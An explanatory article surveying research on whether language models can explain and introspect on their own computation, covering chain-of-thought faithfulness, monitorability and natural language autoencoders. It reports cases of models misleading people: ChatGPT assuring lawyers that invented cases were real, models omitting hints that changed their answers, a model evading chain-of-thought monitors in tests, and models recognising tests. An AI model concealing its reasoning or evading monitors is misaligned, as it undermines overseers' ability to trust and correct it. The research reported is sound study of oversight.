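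Sarkar calls these texts "exoplanations" because they are not part of the process they seem to describe. He mentions the New York lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had cited were real. ChatGPT assured them that the cases were real, and the lawyers filed a brief citing cases that didn't exist. Sarkar suggests that chatbots should say they can't explain their own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against their answer.

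The claim about access is the weak point in Sarkar's argument. While a transformer writes its explanation, its attention heads can read activations from earlier tokens, including those that produced the answer, as long as the answer is still in the conversation. These activations contain some information about the earlier computation. Sarkar may still be right about how models behave, because a model can have access to information without using it, and training on human explanations does little to teach it to use this information.

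### Hints that models don't mention

Researchers can test whether a model can explain its own answers by introducing a known cause. They ask the model the same questions with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model's text mentions the hint.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two studies of how models explain their answers. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues biased models towards certain answers, and the models mostly justified those answers with other reasons. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that used planted hints acknowledged them in only a minority of their chains of thought. In experiments from the 1970s, people also confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably weren't the causes.

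Suppose a model picks option B on 20 of 100 questions, and on 70 of the same 100 when a hint points to B. Ignoring random variation, the hint changed at least 50 answers. If only 15 of the model's explanations mention the hint, at least 35 omit something that changed the model's answer. Those explanations could otherwise be accurate, because the model might work through a question as described and use the hint only to settle a remaining doubt.

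### When the model needs its written steps

A model can use a hint within a single forward pass without mentioning it in its text. But when a task takes more successive steps than the model has layers, the model has to write out some intermediate results, so a person who reads the text is reading part of the computation.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) suppressed the concepts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed most ready to put into words. This harmed the model's answers to school maths problems much less when it wrote out the steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues think the written steps held information that the model would otherwise have had to keep in its activations.

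Readers can't easily tell from the text alone whether a model needed a particular step. Claude Opus 4.5 can complete "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" in a single pass, and Gurnee and colleagues saw 21, 42 and 49 become prominent in its activations at successively later layers. If the model wrote those steps down, they might describe its method accurately, but it wouldn't depend on them. One test is to change the written 21 to 22 and let the model continue. If it answers 51, it used the written number. If it answers 49, it either relied on its own calculation or noticed the mistake.

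Even when a model needs the text, the argument shows only that the tokens carry the information. A reader may not be able to recognise it, because a model could in principle use ordinary words as a code, which researchers call steganography.

Developers already rely on chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitorability, meaning how well this works, is lower for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. It sometimes evaded monitoring in tests where OpenAI pushed it to do so. OpenAI found no evidence of steganography and concludes that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning, as one would expect from the argument about hard tasks.

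These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. Astra also broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. But OpenAI takes the trend seriously and says it shows the need for ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought. Gizmodo points out that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

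### Can a model detect its own internal states?

Some researchers have asked whether models can report anything about their internal states that an outsider couldn't work out from the models' behaviour. This is a more basic question than whether models can explain their answers. Philosophers call the ability to know such things about oneself privileged access. For example, a person knows that they are hungry without watching themselves eat.

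A model's correct report about itself isn't enough to show that it can introspect. For example, a model can often identify its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token, but *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) notes that another model can infer the temperature just as well from the same text. Models can also judge whether sentences are grammatical, but a model's judgements match its own probabilities no better than they match other models' probabilities. However, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites evidence that a model trained to predict its own behaviour does better than other models trained to predict that behaviour.

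Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried a more direct test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He told models that he might inject "thoughts" into their activations. On some trials he then added a vector for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and on others he added nothing. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injection and then named the concept. It did so before the injection had affected its text in a way that revealed the concept, so it can't have learned of the injection by reading its own output.

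Macar, Yang and colleagues repeated the test on open-weights models in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). To count as having identified a concept, a model had to say that it noticed an injected thought about that concept or a closely related one, not just that it was having its "usual thoughts" about the concept. They report that the models detected injections at modest rates and never reported one when there was none. In these experiments, a model's report of an injection was therefore reliable, but its failure to report one was only weak evidence that there was none. The ability was absent after pretraining and appeared during later training.

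*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that when a concept was injected into large open models, they could tell that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept, and they often made one up.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) doubts that these tests demonstrate introspection. In one type of test, models had to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations, but simple classifiers given only the input did equally well. In another, models had to detect tampering with their activations, but they couldn't reliably distinguish it from changes to the input. The paper concludes that the models may only be detecting that something is odd.

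*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is more positive. Following Lindsey, it counts a report as introspective only if it meets four conditions:

1. It describes the internal state correctly.
2. It would change if that state changed.
3. The state influences it internally, and not through text the model has already written.
4. It comes from a representation of the state itself, rather than from a direct translation of the state into words.

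The study changed models' activations while keeping the visible text fixed and found that the models' reports depended on the change, which is good evidence for the second condition. The fourth condition is the hardest to establish, and Singh and colleagues are most sceptical about it.

Even a clear success on these injection tests would be only a first step toward explaining why a model answered "Austin". The model would also have to report which internal states led to which others, and none of the tests measures whether it can.

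### Translating activations into text

Another approach is to train a separate model to describe activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) do this with two modified copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector in place of a token and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the vector from the description alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes English as taking the place of the learned dictionary in a sparse autoencoder.

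Untrained copies produce nonsense, because they have never received an activation as if it were a token. The researchers therefore start with examples written by Claude Opus 4.5. It reads a text and describes what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of it. The verbaliser learns to produce these descriptions from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the descriptions. After that, reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small error, while the reconstructor learns to reduce the same error. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

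FVE = 1 − mean ‖h − ĥ‖² / mean ‖h − h̄‖²,

where ĥ is the reconstructed vector and h̄ the average one. Guessing the average every time scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The first stage typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8.

This training doesn't reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the two copies could have developed a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

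The verbaliser could also score well by copying the input. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a version that reads activations from 12 consecutive tokens. Its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text, while the standard version's repeated 2.8. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, without a description, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for this autoencoder. Much of a good score can therefore come from information already in the text.

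Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions match something the model uses. They returned to the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. In the description of the activation at the line break, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and changed related words to fit. They then reconstructed vectors from the old and new descriptions and added the difference to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

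In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on it. An attribution graph supported this account by showing that features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem.

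Descriptions can also reveal things that models leave out of their text. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions indicated that Claude recognised a test on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. The figure for real conversations was below 1%. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested, the measured rate rose or fell as expected. They advise using such figures only for comparisons, because the rate depends on arbitrary choices such as how many tokens to examine.

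### Fluent descriptions that are false

The verbaliser's descriptions often include invented details. For the carrot couplet, one description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, another named a source that the text didn't mention. The researchers can catch these errors by checking the prompt, but they can't check claims about the model's internal processing this way.

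A false claim can even improve the reconstruction. The name of the wrong Korean source still indicates that the text is about Korean history. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that true claims mattered most for reconstruction, followed by false but related claims, and then unrelated ones. The pattern was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examined this problem by scoring descriptions of an activation on how well the activation could be reconstructed from them. The true description scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it scored higher than a version of itself with one, two or four claims made false only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. A good reconstruction score is therefore strong evidence that a description belongs to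 the right activation, but weak evidence for any particular claim in it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, since these are more often true. They found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. But in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that the rate rose in the models they trained. They slowed the rise by training the verbaliser on the whole range of activations that fit a description, instead of a single one.

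The verbaliser may also draw on its own knowledge. In one test, an AI auditor without access to the model's training data repeated the search for the objective that Marks and colleagues had planted. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder, and less than 3% of the time with other tools. But the verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, so it may already have known the objective. This is not a problem for an audit, where any true lead helps, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the objective was in the activation the verbaliser described.

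These descriptions cover what an activation may contain at one point in the network, so they aren't narrative explanations either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions give no insight into the algorithm that produced the activation.

### How much a model can put into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also worry that some information in activations can't be expressed in language at all. Gurnee and colleagues looked for the part that can. For each layer ℓ, they estimated how a small change to an activation affects the final layer's vectors at the same and later tokens, averaged over a thousand texts:

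J_ℓ = mean of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t.

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ, and then by the matrix that turns final vectors into token scores, gives a list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Because J_ℓ is an average over many contexts, the list reflects what the model could say across them rather than what it is about to say in one.

About 25 such words are active at a typical token in the middle layers. Together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, but they strongly affect what the model reports. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's vector for each concept into the part made up of these word directions, which accounted for about 6–7% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping the first part for that of another concept put the new concept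 among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder by the same amount.

The same directions affect reasoning that the model doesn't write out. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with one unstated step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. A model that reports such a step could therefore be drawing on a representation it also used to reach the answer, which counts against the strongest reading of Sarkar's argument.

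The method covers only concepts that fit in a single token, so it may miss others that the model can express. The directions it finds may also account for more of the computation than their small share of the variance suggests. But many tasks hardly depend on these directions. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify a text's sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions when the most active ones were suppressed, but its accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell to near zero.

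One experiment shows how this limits self-explanation. Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage whose lines were all about the same length and broke its own lines at roughly the right place. No numbers appeared among its active words, and swapping any count in the forties for one in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared, the model answered "46", and the same swap changed its answer to "65". The model can therefore state the line length correctly, but it gets that answer from a representation it doesn't use to decide where to break the line.
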